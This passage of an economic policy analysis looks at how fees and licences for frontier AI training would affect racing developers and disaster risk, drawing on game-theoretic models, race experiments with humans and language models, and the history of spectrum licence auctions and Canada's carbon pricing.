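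A fee of 10 on whoever deploys first would end this race. At a value of 30, the first developer would then expect to lose 22, so both would rather follow. Neither would deploy until the model was worth 50, the value at which deploying first breaks even before the fee. The fee works only because the follower doesn't owe it. A licence fee that both developers had paid at entry wouldn't change the gap between −12 for deploying first and −14 for following.

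### When dearer computing makes models safer

A compute fee acts earlier, while developers are still deciding how to use their chips. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, so a developer with three units of performance beats a rival with one unit 75% of the time. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

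A developer's performance is *p* = *BX*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing it uses for performance. Its safety is *s* = *AX*ₛ^α*p*^(−θ), where *X*ₛ is the computing it uses for safety. Safety is the odds that this developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means a nine in ten chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance grow with computing, and θ determines how much harder it is to make a better model safe.

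When the price of computing rises, developers buy less of it for both purposes. Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, two developers each have safety odds of 9 to 1, and a fee makes both halve all their computing. If θ is 2, each developer's odds improve to 12.7 to 1, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 81% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1 and that chance falls to 78%. Both developers do less safety work in either case, so the fee helps only when the benefit of weaker models, which are easier to make safe, outweighs that loss.

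Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, and Jensen and colleagues don't estimate it. They mention evidence that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, as a possible case where cheaper computing would help. If θ increases as models become more capable, a compute fee could do harm now and good later, which would favour a rising schedule. A fee on performance work alone should avoid much of the problem, but auditors would have to distinguish that work from safety work, and the AI Futures Project doubts that they could.

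In this model, a licence fee has no effect on safety as long as every developer stays in the race, because it doesn't change the price of another unit of computing.

Unequal fees do have an effect, since a discount for one developer works like a subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy, however, can make a disaster more likely. When θ is high, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer than the one behind, because a closer race leads both to cut corners. If θ is high enough, it is best to subsidise neither. Many proposals exempt smaller developers from a fee, but when θ is high, an exemption that helped them catch up would make the race more dangerous.

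Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them. Developers in the model choose once and can't leave.

### A fee for arranging cooperation

Kapelko proposes a different kind of charge. An intermediary would arrange deals in which two developers share computing, data or research findings, and would charge a fee for each one. It would spend the money on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Taking part would be voluntary, so the fee would have to be less than both the deal's value to the pair and what it would cost them to arrange it themselves.

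A deal makes both developers more valuable, but it also brings deployment forward and leaves less time for safety research. The corrective fee equals the expected damage from that lost time:

fee = λe^(−λτ) × *D* × 2(*k* − 1)/μ

The last part is the time lost. Cooperation multiplies the partners' value by *k*, and that value grows anyway at rate μ. A disaster causes damage *D*. After τ years of safety research, the probability of a disaster is e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which the research makes deployment safer. Each lost year raises that probability by about λe^(−λτ).

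The table shows how the fee changes as safety knowledge grows, which in this model means a higher λ. It assumes five years of safety research, a deal that brings deployment forward by a tenth of a year, and damage of 10,000.

| λ | Probability of disaster | Fee per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 78% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 61 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 74 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 54 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 15 |

The fee rises at first, even though deployment is getting safer. When researchers know very little, an extra month of their work prevents hardly any harm, so a deal that takes a month away from them does little damage. As they learn, an extra month prevents more harm, until there is little danger left to remove. The fee peaks when λ equals 1/τ, which is 0.2 here.

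Because the fees pay for safety research, safety knowledge also grows more slowly when the fee later falls. Kapelko suggests that the intermediary could instead keep the fee fixed and accept spending too much on safety research towards the end. Doubling the number of deals would cut the time needed to end the losing race by only about 30%. If too much of the research also made AI more capable, no number of deals would be enough.

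Developers could also cheat. Two companies that had met through the intermediary could make their next deal directly and keep the fee. Kapelko's answer is to exclude anyone caught doing this, so that a cheat saves half of one fee now but loses all its later deals. With one deal a period and a gain of *g* for each developer before the fee, cheating doesn't pay if

fee/2 < (*g* − fee/2) × γ/(1 − γ)

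where γ is the discount factor, the value today of 1 due next period. Suppose *g* is 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, a stream of 1 a period starting next period is worth 9 today. With a fee of 18, a cheat would save 9 and give up deals worth 1 a period, also worth 9 in total, so any fee below 18 holds. At a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 1, and the fee has to stay below 10.

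One developer's exit would lower these limits. If one of three developers left, each of the others would have one possible partner instead of two. If each then made a deal only every other period on average, the limits would fall to about 16 and 7. A fee of 17 that had held with three developers might collapse with two.

The scheme charges for deals, not training, so a developer that worked alone would pay nothing however large its training runs. It also rests on assumptions that nobody has tested: that deals between rivals are very valuable, that developers can't easily arrange them on their own, that the others would notice and exclude a developer that cheated, and that funders can pick safety research that doesn't speed up AI. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure *D* or λ, and that government projects could ignore the intermediary.

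### What a corrective charge leaves in place

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why racing developers go too fast. Each developer bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each improves its odds of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. In Gan's illustrative numbers, three developers race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each puts half of its computing into capability research. They take 18 months, with a 75% probability of disaster, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If a rule held all three to the same pace, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability of disaster would be 6%.

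Gan doesn't model a tax, but one of his cases resembles a corrective tax. Each developer counts all the danger that its own research creates for the group, as it would if it had to pay for its rivals' share. It then puts only 3.1% of its computing into capability research, and the probability of disaster drops to 33%. The contest for the prize accounts for the gap between 33% and 6%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same change lowers it to about 8%, compared with 4% under the common rule.

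A charge that slows developers to the common pace must also cancel the gain from arriving first. Gan's formulas put the charge at about 2.7% of a developer's expected payoff for each month it saves, with 2.5 percentage points of that due to the contest. A developer that expected to make $100 billion would owe about $2.7 billion for each month saved. But Gan counts only what developers stand to lose. A corrective tax that included the harm to everyone else would be much higher, and might slow the race enough without a separate charge for the contest.

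The form of the charge also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers that each decide when to stop advancing for good. A developer that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. If its rival is not advancing, a developer stops when the risk from going further exceeds the percentage by which its profits would grow.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, and another step would add 10 a year at a 15% risk of a disaster that destroys the industry. The developer stops, because a 10% gain doesn't justify a 15% risk of losing all its income. A 20% tax on profits wouldn't change that, since it would reduce the income to 80 and the gain to 8. But suppose the government charges 50 a year for as long as the developer sells frontier models, whether or not it still trains them. The developer now has only 50 a year to lose, and the step still adds 10,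 so it goes ahead because the gain is 20% for the same 15% risk.

A fee due only during training has the opposite effect, because a developer can avoid it by stopping. If the risk were 8%, the developer would take the step without a fee, because at an interest rate of 10% the extra profit is worth 100 today and the expected loss is 80. A charge of more than 20 for the step would deter the developer. A government that wants an annual licence fee to slow the race should therefore cancel the fee once a developer stops training.

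### When one developer leaves

If one of Gan's three developers stops, the other two slow down.

| Developers racing | Computing used for capability research | Length of race | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With fewer developers in the race, each has fewer rivals to take the prize from and bears a larger share of the danger it creates. Gan measures the pressure to race by how much accumulated risk another month's delay must remove before a developer will accept the delay. That threshold is 8.3 percentage points with three developers and 5.0 with two.

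These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure on the remaining two falls only from 8.3 to about 7.5 points. The risk still falls in Gan's calculations, partly because one fewer developer is adding to it.

Much would also depend on what happened to the departing company's chips and staff. Gan assumes that the other developers don't get them. If they did, they would have more resources for the race, although Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which developers devote less of a fixed pool of resources to speed when fewer of them share it. A developer that left the scheme by moving abroad would still be in the race.

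A fee may also slow one developer without driving it out, for instance because it has less cash than its rivals. Gan finds that this reduces the risk of disaster much less than slowing everyone. If one of the three almost stops its capability research, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of disaster falls to 57%, but it would fall nearly four times as far if all three almost stopped. A smaller slowdown could even lead the rivals to speed up, if the prize is worth less than three times what each developer would have without it.

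Fudenberg and Koh show that the effect of one developer quitting the race depends on when it quits. If it quits early, while the danger is still low, the remaining developer continues at least as far as a company with no rival would. After a certain later point, each developer would stop if it immediately saw the other stop, so a fee that made one quit then could end the race.

When one developer stops, its rivals need to find out quickly. If the news is delayed, each developer would prefer to stop second, and the technology advances further while they wait. If the news is very slow, they may keep racing until disaster strikes. A public register of training licence holders would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't always help. When developers only partly trust each other, faster news can tempt each of them to wait for another to move first.

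### Whether to slow down early or late

In *Racing to Ruin*, a developer that stops cannot restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can pause and restart, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen whenever the leading developer's capabilities are ahead of safety. If that danger is low, both developers race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety without any government telling them to, and in between either can happen. When one developer is ahead, the follower keeps racing, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

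The risk of racing is another reason to be careful with a charge that rises on a fixed schedule. If the government's share of profits grew every year, developers would become more impatient, as Sinn's oil owners do, and Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience makes racing more likely.

A share that grows with the developer's capability, by contrast, can give developers reason to slow down at lower levels of danger. In the model, a developer's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If safety advances at a fraction *g* of the developers' top speed, keeping pace with safety pays at least as well as racing when the weighted average danger from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). With *g* at 0.5, α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, that threshold is 5% a year. A tax that took enough of the growth to lower α to 0.26 would reduce it to 3%, so developers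 would have reason to slow down for dangers between 3% and 5% a year that they would otherwise have ignored.

Restraint is also harder to sustain if developers can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can keep a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A compute fee billed during training would shorten that time if the government published the bills.

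The case for slowing down early comes from growth in computing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of disaster under a ceiling without reaching any milestone more than 12 months late. The developer first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development path. In Gan's scenario, the available computing quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing for capability research instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety work. A late pause can't reduce the risks the developer has already run.

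One version of this plan leaves an 8% probability of disaster, compared with 75% at full speed. It gives up 13% of the value of services to customers over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

The delayed developer uses as much compute for capability research as before, so a constant compute fee would cost it the same and give it little reason to wait. A fee that started high and fell over time would encourage it to wait. But this model represents rivals only through the 12-month deadline, which stands for the lead a country can safely lose. In a real race, the falling fee would work only if every developer expected the others to wait as well.

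### Races between people and between language models

Real developers may not be as calculating as the ones in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the part of companies in an online race, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. They recruited the participants through the website Prolific and had them play in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

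The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those with 60%, and a separate test of each person's attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. For someone who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

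The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. But among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

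The rules may also explain part of the pattern. A player with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe, collect the extra 1.4 and face no setback. For a player sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe round would add almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing the prize, an expected loss of almost 7. So a player who was behind had a good financial reason to take risks, even if fear of losing played no part. A real developer in second place would still face a risk of disaster, because its model can cause one too.

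In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models as the players. In the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model's choices followed a narrower set of patterns than people's did.

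Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the researchers gave it the persona of an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano, with no persona, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

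The models may not have understood the game. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The researchers treat all their results as exploratory.

Neither experiment included a fee or let players leave the race. They offer some evidence that if a fee put one developer behind and it responded by cutting safety, its rivals would follow. They offer less evidence that the developer would cut safety, and none on whether it would leave the race instead. Small changes to Fernández Domingos and Han's game could test what the developer would do. A charge of 1.4 on each Unsafe round would cancel the immediate gain but leave the extra half step, and players could be allowed to stop early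 and keep what they had earned. Charging only one player in each pair would then show how players respond when the fee has put them behind.

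## Spectrum licences: large fees paid at the start or in instalments

Mobile phone companies have long paid governments for permission to enter a market. They need radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry calls and data. Networks using the same frequencies in the same place would interfere with each other, so governments license spectrum to a few companies, often by auction. In the 1990s the American government sold some licences on credit, and the Indian government charged a yearly fee. In 2000 several European governments collected very large sums at the start. Some companies stopped paying or gave up under each of these arrangements.

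### NextWave and the American C block

In 1993, Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages commercial spectrum in the United States, to auction licences. Congress worried that large companies would buy them all, so it told the FCC to consider letting others pay in instalments. The FCC reserved one group of frequencies, the C block, for smaller companies and let the winners pay over ten years.

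According to the FCC's *Installment Payment Financing for Personal Communications Services (PCS) Licensees* (1997), a small company could pay 90% of its bid over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Its payments therefore rose steeply after the sixth year. At an interest rate of 7%, for example, a company that bid $100 million would pay $10 million at the start, $6.3 million a year for six years, and then about $26.6 million a year for four. If its investors wanted a return of 14% a year, those payments would be worth about $70 million on the day of the auction.

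Cheap credit therefore explains only some of the high bidding. The auction ended on 6 May 1996, and the C block's 493 licences sold for about $10.2 billion. The FCC found that many small winners had paid no more than companies in other blocks, while a handful of large bidders had offered extremely high prices for major cities, even after allowing for the credit.

Instalments also encourage gambling. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either $150 million or $50 million, with equal probability. A company that has to pay in full at the start will bid up to the average, $100 million. A company that pays 10% now, and can walk away from the rest if the licence turns out badly, can bid up to about $136 million and still break even. Half the time it would lose its $13.6 million deposit, and half the time it would gain the same amount. It would therefore outbid any company that intended to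 pay in full whatever the licence turned out to be worth.

NextWave, a company formed in 1995 to bid for these licences, won 63 of them with bids of $4.74 billion. It paid about $500 million at the start. In January 1997 the F block, another group of frequencies reserved for smaller companies, sold for $642 million. F-block licences carried a third as much spectrum as C-block ones, so the price per unit of spectrum had fallen by about 80% in eight months. Smaller licences and less generous credit may account for part of the drop.

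Several C-block winners, including NextWave, then had trouble raising money. In March 1997 the FCC suspended the instalments at the request of some of them. That autumn it offered to let companies return half their spectrum and have their debt halved, or return all their licences and owe nothing more. A company returning half had to do so across a whole region, so it couldn't give back only the spectrum for which it had overpaid.

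The FCC would not let anyone keep a licence for less than the full bid. It later told the Supreme Court that large-scale debt forgiveness would have been unfair to other bidders and would have undermined the credibility of its auctions. NextWave took none of the options and filed for bankruptcy on 8 June 1998, the deadline for choosing one.

A bankruptcy court decided that when NextWave took on the debt, the licences were worth far less than it had bid. The court cut the company's $4.74 billion obligation to just over $1 billion and let it keep the licences. An appeals court reversed that decision, because the FCC had chosen NextWave over other bidders based on the amount it had promised to pay. NextWave then offered to pay the whole debt at once. The FCC refused, arguing that the licences had cancelled automatically when NextWave missed the final payment deadline in October 1998. The FCC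 auctioned the same spectrum again, and the bids came to $15.85 billion.

In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the FCC could not cancel the licences. An appeals court had ruled the same way in 2001. The rulings undid the second auction, so the government never collected the $15.85 billion. American bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely for failing to pay a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for insisting on payment, but the Court held that its motive was irrelevant. The Court also noted that the law hadn't required the FCC to sell licences on credit (*FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, 2003). Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, asked why the government alone should be unable to repossess something when the buyer stopped paying (UPI, 2003).

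The government had tried to settle earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles Airwaves Dispute With NextWave* describes a $16 billion deal under which NextWave would have given up the licences, but the deal needed approval from Congress and never took effect. The two sides settled in April 2004. NextWave gave up at least 90% of its spectrum, counting licences it had already sold to another operator, and the FCC (2004) expected to collect $1.6 billion in cash. This time the FCC avoided any arrangement that left NextWave owing it money. NextWave kept 30 licences in 25 markets, according to eWeek's *NextWave Spectrum Battle Ends*.

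The price was too high, and NextWave could not borrow once expected profits fell. But the instalment schedule turned a bad purchase into a default. If the government had required full payment in 1996, NextWave probably couldn't have raised the $4.74 billion, and another company would have won. If NextWave had paid in full, its investors would have suffered the loss and the government would have kept the money. The fall in value seems to have been temporary, since bidders offered more than three times as much for the same spectrum less than three years after the bankruptcy. Most of the spectrum lay idle in the meantime.

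The NextWave litigation reached five federal courts. In *Lessons From The NextWave Saga*, Rogovin and Citron (2005), both former FCC lawyers, argue that the Supreme Court treated the FCC like any other creditor because the agency had chosen to act like one, by taking promissory notes and a security claim on the licences. A government that sold a ten-year training licence on credit might be treated the same way. It would probably be safer to sell permission one year at a time, with payment in advance. A developer that didn't pay would then owe nothing, and its permission would run out.

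The FCC had stopped offering instalments for future auctions before NextWave's bankruptcy. Its *Competitive Bidding Proceeding* (1998) replaced them with discounts of 35% for companies with average yearly revenue of up to $3 million, 25% up to $15 million and 15% up to $40 million. A winner that sold its licence to a company too large to qualify had to repay the whole discount if it sold in the first two years, 75% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 25% in the fifth. A similar rule for AI would keep a large developer from buying a small one just to get a cheaper training licence.

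### India's rising fees

India's first mobile licences, for its four largest cities, also had a schedule of rising annual fees. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Licensing Framework for Telecom* lists them in millions of rupees.

| Year of licence | Bombay | Delhi | Calcutta | Madras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 to 6 | 180 | 120 | 90 | 60 |
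| 7 | 240 | 160 | 120 | 80 |

From the fourth year, an operator owed the amount in the table or 5,000 rupees per subscriber, whichever was higher. In Bombay, the fixed amount for that year equalled the charge for 36,000 subscribers, so an operator with more subscribers than that paid more, but one with fewer got no reduction. The government therefore shared in any unexpected success, while the operator bore all the risk of failure.

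Outside these cities, companies bid for licences covering larger regions called circles. Customers signed up more slowly than the companies had expected. According to ThePrint, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) concluded in a 1999 study that the operators had failed financially partly because of a shortage of subscribers, unused infrastructure and the licence fees. Companies fell behind with their fees, and the government went to court to recover the money.

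From August 1999, the Department of Telecommunications' *New Telecom Policy, 1999* (1999) let operators pay a share of their revenue instead of a fixed fee. The share was 15% at first, and the government later set it at 12%, 10% or 8% of adjusted gross revenue depending on the area, according to an answer in the Parliament of India. At 12%, an operator with revenue of 500 million rupees would owe 60 million, and it would need revenue of 2 billion to owe as much as Bombay's seventh-year fee.

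To help choose the percentage, TRAI (2000) used data from fifteen operators, six of them in the large cities, to project each operator's cash flow and its investors' return under different revenue shares. A regulator could use the same method to estimate how much an AI developer could pay before leaving became more profitable, but it would also need to know what the developer could earn elsewhere. The developer would have good reason to understate its prospects at home.

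In exchange for the new terms, operators had to pay their arrears and accept new competitors in the market. Outlook India's *End Of The Licence Raj* adds that every operator in a circle had to accept the change, or all of them would stay on the fixed fee. This stopped any company from competing on easier terms than its rivals, but it also let a strong company keep a weaker one on the fixed fee by refusing the change. Twenty mobile companies with 34 licences accepted, along with six fixed-line companies. The government had to extend the deadline for arrears from 31 January to 15 March 2000, as a minister told the Parliament of India (2000).

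Milind Deora, a minister in a later government, said the change had cost the state 435 billion rupees. By his calculation, reported in *Moving from fixed licences to revenue-sharing caused a Rs 435.23 billion loss*, operators would have paid 584 billion rupees in fixed fees over the life of their licences, and the government collected 148 billion. But he assumed that companies already in arrears would have survived and paid every later instalment in full, which seems very unlikely. The true loss was probably much smaller, and India may even have gained if the companies would otherwise have closed.

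The evidence doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the fees and how much to the lack of customers. A lower fixed fee might have been enough to prevent it. But the schedule made the problem worse, because the fee rose as the licence aged, whether or not the business had grown. A compute fee with a constant price carries a similar risk if a developer's training runs grow faster than its revenue.

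India kept its operators by giving up its fee schedule, but the concession also rewarded some of the companies that had bid too much. A more cautious company might have won a circle if it had known that the government would later replace the fixed fee. Bidders in the next auction could reasonably expect the same treatment. The FCC gave the same concern about future bidders as its reason for refusing to forgive NextWave's debt, and it spent years in court defending its schedule.

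### The European 3G auctions

In 2000 several European governments auctioned licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which would bring the internet to mobile phones. The British auction ended on 27 April and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of the country's gross national product, according to *The Biggest Auction Ever* (Binmore and Klemperer, 2001). Binmore and Klemperer had helped to design the auction. Germany raised about €50 billion in August, more than €8 billion for each of its six licences.

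Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, reports that revenue from licences of similar value ranged from €20 per inhabitant in Switzerland to €650 in Britain. He blames poor auction designs in some countries, which let companies collude or deterred new bidders. An auction therefore doesn't always reveal what a licence is worth. For example, if only four developers wanted four frontier training licences, they could all pay the minimum price.

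Two of the six German winners abandoned their 3G plans, and neither got its licence fee back. Mobilcom, a mobile phone company with no network of its own, had borrowed heavily and relied on its shareholder France Télécom to pay for a 3G network. France Télécom withdrew its support in 2002, and Mobilcom returned the licence the following year. Quam, a joint venture between Telefónica of Spain and Sonera of Finland, stopped seeking customers in 2002. The German regulator later revoked Quam's licence because the company hadn't built the network the licence required.

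These companies left to avoid the cost of building a network, not the fee, which they had already paid. By 2002 the technology boom had collapsed, and a newcomer would have had to spend billions more to compete with companies that already had millions of customers. Their decision depended only on future costs and earnings, as in the rule for a developer's choice to stay or leave.

A comparison with other countries also suggests that the price was not the main cause. Britain charged slightly more per inhabitant than Germany, yet all five British winners launched 3G services. In Switzerland, where the price per inhabitant was about a thirtieth of Germany's, another Telefónica venture never built its network and lost its licence. Whatever they had paid, the companies that gave up were newcomers with poor prospects. The German price still hurt Mobilcom, because its debts made it dependent on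 a shareholder that could withdraw.

The German government benefited from charging the fees upfront because it kept all the money. With ten yearly instalments, it would have lost most of the payments from two of its six licensees. However, it did not get the six competing networks it had planned.

### Whether a fee already paid affects later investment

Economists have traditionally argued that a large upfront fee shouldn't affect prices or investment once a company has paid it. Sims, in *Do spectrum costs have any effect on consumer prices?*, compares a phone company to a landlord who has paid too much for a house. If similar houses nearby rent for £500 a month, the landlord can't charge £1,000, however much the house cost. Likewise, a phone company should charge whatever price earns it the most and build every mast that will more than pay for itself. Binmore and Klemperer used this argument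 to defend raising money through auctions, since most taxes discourage useful activity and a sunk payment should do so much less.

Some early evidence supported them. In 2000 Kwerel found no sign in American data that licence fees raised phone prices, and studies by Bauer in 2003 and Morris in 2005 also found no effect on prices.

The argument assumes that a company can always borrow for a profitable project. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash and can build a network for $6 billion that will return $6.9 billion a year later. If its cash would otherwise earn 5%, the network is worth building, because the same $6 billion would grow to only $6.3 billion. Now suppose the company has just spent $8 billion on a licence and has $2 billion left. It has to borrow the other $4 billion, and lenders worried about its finances charge 25%. It would have to repay $5 billion and give up the $2.1 billion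 that its own cash would have grown to, for a total of $7.1 billion. It doesn't build the network, although the network's cost and return haven't changed.

This effect should be strongest for companies like Mobilcom and weakest for those with large profits from other businesses. Frontier AI has both kinds of company. A front-loaded fee might not affect training at a company that can pay it from advertising or cloud computing profits, but a start-up might have to cut its next training run or its safety research.

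A fee can also affect prices if managers include sunk costs when they set prices, which economists don't expect them to do. *Do high spectrum prices damage investment incentives and increase consumer prices?* cites work by Al-Najjar, Baliga and a colleague on companies that do this. These researchers think it is most likely in markets that are neither fully competitive nor monopolies, such as most mobile markets. If one company raises its prices to recover its fee, its few rivals may follow, and none of them loses many customers. Frontier AI also has only a few main suppliers.

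Companies that treat licence fees as sunk once paid still consider them when deciding whether to enter a market. *Impact of spectrum prices on consumers* points out that a one-off fee raises an operator's average cost, which affects whether it can earn a return in the long term. Companies that expect each new generation of technology to need another expensive licence may not enter at all. If a market offers total profits of $12 billion before licence fees, it can support at most four companies when each licence costs $3 billion, and at most three when each costs $4 billion. Customers may then pay more because there is less competition, even though every company treats the fee as sunk after paying it.

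Much of the evidence that high fees harm customers comes from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which wants lower fees. According to Sims, a report it commissioned from the consultancy NERA found a significant correlation between lower spectrum costs and lower mobile data prices. The GSMA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2018) argues that fees affect business decisions even after companies have paid them, and recommends setting minimum auction prices below a cautious estimate of the spectrum's value.

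The correlation could also arise because high prices cause high fees, since companies will bid more for a licence in a country where they expect to charge high prices. A government that charges too much for spectrum may also regulate badly in other ways. The GSMA's *The impact of spectrum prices* (2019) acknowledges that earlier research had left the question of causation open, and tries to answer it with statistical models covering many consumer outcomes.

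Kuś, who studied Poland's expensive 4G licence auction, finds both the theory and the earlier studies inconclusive. The sunk-cost argument is weakest for companies that are short of credit. There is much less reason to think a one-off fee holds back a company with plenty of cash, unless it expects to pay another one soon.

### How a training licence differs from a spectrum licence

Governments can charge for spectrum more easily than for AI training because a spectrum licence is only valid in the country that issues it. A company that wants to serve phones in Munich can't use a cheaper licence from another country, so it must pay for German spectrum or leave the German market. An AI developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, so it may be able to avoid the fee without losing its customers. Spectrum prices are therefore a poor guide to what a developer would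 pay to train in a particular country.

A spectrum licence also gives its holder exclusive use of certain frequencies. These are valuable because they are scarce, and the holder can usually sell them with the regulator's approval. If the government sells an ordinary training licence to any developer that pays, the licence has no resale value and is worth only what the developer gains by training legally in that country. Tradable permits under a tight cap would be closer to spectrum licences, since one developer's permits would be unavailable to the others.

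A spectrum licence can still be valuable after its holder stops paying. NextWave's frequencies attracted high bids when the FCC auctioned them again, and the FCC offered to cancel debts in return for licences for the same reason. A government that took back an ordinary training licence would have nothing to sell. It also could not undo any training already completed, and the developer could still have the model.

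Unused licences matter less in AI than in spectrum if the government wants to slow training. Phone users lost out during the years when NextWave's spectrum lay unused, and regulators often require companies to build networks by a certain date to prevent this. If a developer paid for permits for 10²⁶ FLOP and never used them, a regulator that wanted less training would have no reason to take them back, unless the developer had bought them to keep them from a rival.

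## Charges that rose after firms had entered: carbon, banks, nuclear plants and auditors

The mobile phone companies knew what they had agreed to pay when they took their licences, even if they later regretted it. Other charges rise for firms that are already in business and never bid for a licence. Canada announced yearly increases in its carbon price long in advance, while Britain raised a levy on banks in a series of budgets. An American nuclear plant can owe more because another plant has closed. After 2002, small American audit firms faced inspections that hadn't existed when they took on their clients. Only Canada's charge was strictly a rising schedule, but all these payers had to decide how to respond to a cost that had grown since they entered.

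### Canada's carbon price

The Canadian government introduced its fuel charge in 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Carbon Markets In Transition*. Fuel suppliers owed the charge and passed it on to drivers and households through higher prices. Large industrial plants were under a separate system and paid only for emissions above a limit. Provinces could run their own versions if they met a federal standard.

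The Government of Canada's *Update to the Pan-Canadian Approach to Carbon Pollution Pricing 2023-2030* later set a minimum price for every year to 2030, starting at $65 a tonne in 2023 and rising by $15 a year to $170. Provinces with their own carbon levies had to put every year's price into their laws or regulations, so that each increase would happen automatically by 1 April. Provinces that used emissions caps instead of levies couldn't loosen them to make room for new industry. None of the proposals for charging AI training contains a timetable this firm.

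In March 2025, the government set the fuel charge to zero from 1 April, the date on which it was due to rise from $80 to $95. It did this by regulation, so it didn't have to wait for Parliament to change the law (Government of Canada, *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025*, 2025). In May, the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) proposed repealing most of the charging rules, retroactive to 1 April. The federal government had made the provinces fix their prices years ahead, but it could quickly remove its own charge.

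The industrial price survived, on a lower path. The table gives both in Canadian dollars a tonne.

| Year | Original schedule | Fuel charge | Industrial price, as revised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 2024 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2025 | 95 | 0 from 1 April | 95 |
| 2026 | 110 | 0 | 95 |
| 2027 | 125 | 0 | 100 |
| 2028 | 140 | 0 | 100 |
| 2029 | 155 | 0 | 100 |
| 2030 | 170 | 0 | 115 |

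A plant that exceeded its limit by the same amount every year from 2026 to 2030 would pay 27% less than under the original schedule. After 2030, the price will rise by $3 a year to $130 in 2035, then by 1.5% a year to $140 in 2040, according to *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026) by ICAP, an international partnership of governments with carbon markets.

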